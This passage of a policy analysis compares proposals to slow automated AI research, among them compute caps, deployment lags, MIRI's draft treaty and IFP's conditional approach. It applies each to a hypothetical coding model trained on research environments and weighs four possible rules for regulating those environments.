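| **All capabilities work** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If the test case's RL still took 10% of the company's computing power, it would use half of the 20% allowance. The company would have to fit all its pretraining, other experiments and internal research agents into the other half, or shrink the RL. The company would have 2.7 times as much computing power for customers (51 ÷ 19), so it could earn more from its existing model if there was enough demand, but its next model would arrive later or improve less.

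The limit lets the company choose which capabilities work to give up. A company that wanted an automated researcher could cut its office tasks and keep every research environment, since a better research agent would help it get more from a smaller budget. The total would fall as required, but AI research would make up a larger share of the remaining training.

A percentage cap also lets capabilities work grow with the company's total computing power. If that total rose by a factor of 3.3, capabilities work at 20% would use as much computing power as it had at 66%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

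Limits could also help foreign competitors catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. It concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a step takes ten times as much (an assumed figure), cutting capabilities work from 66% to 20% sets a developer back about half a step, because log₁₀(3.3) ≈ 0.52.

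### Rules about using the finished model

Some proposals would let a developer train a model on anything but restrict how it uses the model afterwards. Amodei, for example, proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

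The developer in the test case could sell its coding model immediately, but its own researchers would have to wait to use it. An inspector would need to know which models the researchers were using and for what, but wouldn't have to read any graders. The rule would also work if the model had picked up its research skills from ordinary coding tasks, a case that a rule about environments could easily miss.

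Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply that model to research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström considers this far too little. The commitment also doesn't cover training itself, because the 14 days start only when training ends. A model in a research environment may find a better optimiser or a faster kernel during a rollout, and a developer could use those discoveries in its next model without breaking the rule as written.

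In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo compare limits on computing power with two kinds of restriction on use. A lag would require companies to do AI research with older models, for example ones that are six months old. A freeze would bar them from using models above a set level of capability for AI research. They slightly prefer limits on computing power, with low confidence. They think a combination would be best, because a limit slows research immediately while a lag or freeze has more lasting benefits.

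Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds for regulating the overall pace. Regulators could block a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He doesn't specify the thresholds, so the test case could fall above or below them. OpenAI's suggested measure, a model's loss before any RL, would not capture the test case because all the relevant training comes later.

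### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a much stricter treaty. Two of its articles would affect the test case, one because of the size of the training run and the other because of its subject.

*Article IV* measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Countries would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before it started. The report would have to include all the training code, and agency staff would get supervised access to all the data. They could also ask for copies of the model and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities. If the agency did not respond or ask for more time within 30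 days, the run could go ahead.

For the test case, assume that the model uses 100 billion weights for each token and that the run produces 20.7 billion tokens, as in the earlier example of coding and research tasks. With 2 operations per weight to generate each token and 6 to train on it, the total is

8 × 10¹¹ × 2.07 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP

The developer could probably go ahead, but it would have to give the agency its training code, and the agency could inspect the data. Together, the code and data should include the tasks and graders. Counting only the weight updates gives 1.2 × 10²², which is still large enough to require a report. A run with more than about 125 billion tokens would exceed 10²³ and be illegal, whether or not its tasks involved AI research.

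The small models trained inside the environments would fall far below these limits. One attempt at Tian and Yang's speedrun uses eight A100 GPUs for 25 minutes, or at most about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold for reporting would be more than 2,000 times higher. Methods found through this kind of research can still work in much larger models, as the Muon optimiser did.

*Article VIII* is meant to cover such research whatever its size. It restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if those improvements would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. A division of the international agency would classify the restricted research as "Controlled" or "Banned". Countries would have to monitor Controlled research and make it available for review, and prevent Banned research.

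Training the coding model with an established algorithm might not count as restricted research, because the method would not be new. But a set of environments that made models better researchers could count as an improved method, and so could a better optimiser that the model found during a rollout. Faster GPU code could also qualify, since it makes AI more efficient to use. The developer's commercial purpose would not exempt the work. The agency would have to decide whether the work was Controlled or Banned, and could change its decision later.

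*Article VIII* also forbids countries from helping with Banned research by funding it, procuring it or providing controlled tools for it. If the agency banned the research that the coding model was good at, the model might become hard to sell. A customer that only wanted better search suggestions might still be able to buy it, unless its experiments led to improvements that also worked in frontier models.

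Small experiments would be difficult to police. MIRI's related draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would allow no more than 16 H100 GPUs, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. The nanoGPT speedrun uses eight H100s, so a small team could try to improve training methods on unmonitored hardware even if the research was illegal.

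The treaty would reduce the ambiguity in the test case mainly by stopping most frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, which is far from the most capable model today, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. They want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research and keep it halted, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI. They acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful abilities and impose costs on industry, and that it lacks political support.

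### The Institute for Progress's conditional approach

IFP, the Washington think tank where Fist and Khan work, doesn't want a general slowdown now. Its report on automated AI research makes 23 recommendations, beginning with transparency. It says companies should publish information about how far they have automated AI research and what risks this creates, and Congress should require them to disclose how they manage those risks. It also recommends giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and building a data centre designed for verification.

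If stronger action becomes necessary, IFP would first identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Passing a threshold would trigger incentives to shift people and computing power to wider use of AI or to research that makes further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

For now, this approach would not limit the test case. The company might have to disclose how much of its own research the coding model was doing, but the recommendation doesn't specifically require a list of training tasks. If the internal research later passed a threshold, the approach would call for reducing the company's researchers' use of the model while encouraging customers' use of it.

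The training itself would be harder to classify. IFP wants to encourage the development of new AI applications, and the developer could reasonably describe a product for machine-learning engineers as such an application. Dean and Larsen would count the same training as capabilities work. Their approach is easier to apply, but IFP's would do less damage if the risks turn out to be small.

### Four possible rules for environments

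None of these proposals regulates research environments as a separate category. The first three rules in the table are therefore hypothetical, though each adapts part of an existing proposal. The fourth is close to what some of the proposals already contain.

| Rule | Origin | What inspectors must check | Commercial cost | Result for the test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit named kinds of research environment | Hypothetical; adapts *Article VIII*, which restricts research by subject | What every grader rewards | Small for most coding companies, severe for those selling to machine-learning researchers | The speedrun tasks are illegal; similar tasks on search models may be legal |
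| Cap research environments' share of compute | Hypothetical; adapts Dean and Larsen's limit, which covers all capabilities work | The graders, and the compute used by each task and its experiments | Moderate, depending on the cap | Legal up to the cap |
| Require a register of environments | Hypothetical; extends Dean and Larsen's log and the reports under *Article IV* | Whether the register is complete and matches the training | Staff time and the risk of leaks | Legal, but visible to inspectors |
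| Count all RL on frontier models alike | From the sources: *Article IV* limits post-training by size, and Dean and Larsen count nearly all RL | Total compute used for RL | High, because it affects every product that needs RL | The full 10% counts |

A ban on named environments would be easy to get around. If it covered tasks that reward better language models, the developer could replace them with tasks that improve a transformer for ranking search suggestions. The model would still practise editing attention mechanisms, running experiments and reading loss curves. A wider ban on all tasks that train a model would prevent this substitution, but it would also cover the horror-story classifier and much of the ordinary data analysis that customers want.

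A cap would have to specify a unit, since research can make up 2% of a run's tasks but 62% of its GPU-hours. A cap could also lead developers to pad their training with other tasks. Suppose the test case's RL uses 100 units of computing power, 20 of them on machine-learning tasks, and the cap is 10% of RL. The developer could cut those tasks to about 9 units, or it could keep all 20 and meet the cap by raising its other RL from 80 units to 180. Measuring research environments against the company's total computing power would make padding more expensive, but not impossible.

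A register would give inspectors the evidence they need to understand what a developer is training for, though it would not slow anything down by itself. Its main drawback is that it could leak. ChinaTalk says that trailing developers can save money by training on the same RL environments as the leaders. A leaked register with full graders would make this easier, and the research environments would probably be the most valuable part. The developer could reduce the risk by keeping the files on its own premises and giving inspectors supervised access, as *Article IV* does for training data.

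Counting all RL alike is the simplest rule to verify and the hardest to avoid by renaming tasks. It also fits the evidence that training in one area can improve performance in another, as when training on office tasks made a model better at programming. But in the test case, four fifths of the training it restricts is unrelated to machine learning. A company that used RL only to improve its models at customer support or biology would face the same limit, and could fairly complain that it was being restricted because of a risk it did little to create.

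*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader version of this complaint. It argues that fear of recursive self-improvement is producing policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as harmful, although the practice is old, and that some of these policies would block progress in fields such as biomedicine. The essay supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development. On that view, whether people still decide which models to train should matter more to an inspector than whether the coding model learned to speed up training.

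One option in an earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which would treat all training alike. Governments could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference. The requirement would have to specify inference for customers, because generating rollouts for training is also inference. The test case's training would then stop completely, but the developer could keep selling its existing coding model.

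If the aim is to slow AI research, counting all RL is probably better than singling out research environments, because the skills overlap so much and inspectors would have fewer disputes to settle. But inspectors would learn almost nothing about what a developer was training its models to do, so they would still need a register. The two rules would be fairly easy to combine. Dean and Larsen's log already links each R&D job to its code and data, and a company could add what each grader measures and how much training each environment received. The computing limit would apply to the whole 10% in the test case, and inspectors could also see whether the machine-learning tasks grew from a fifth of the RL to half.
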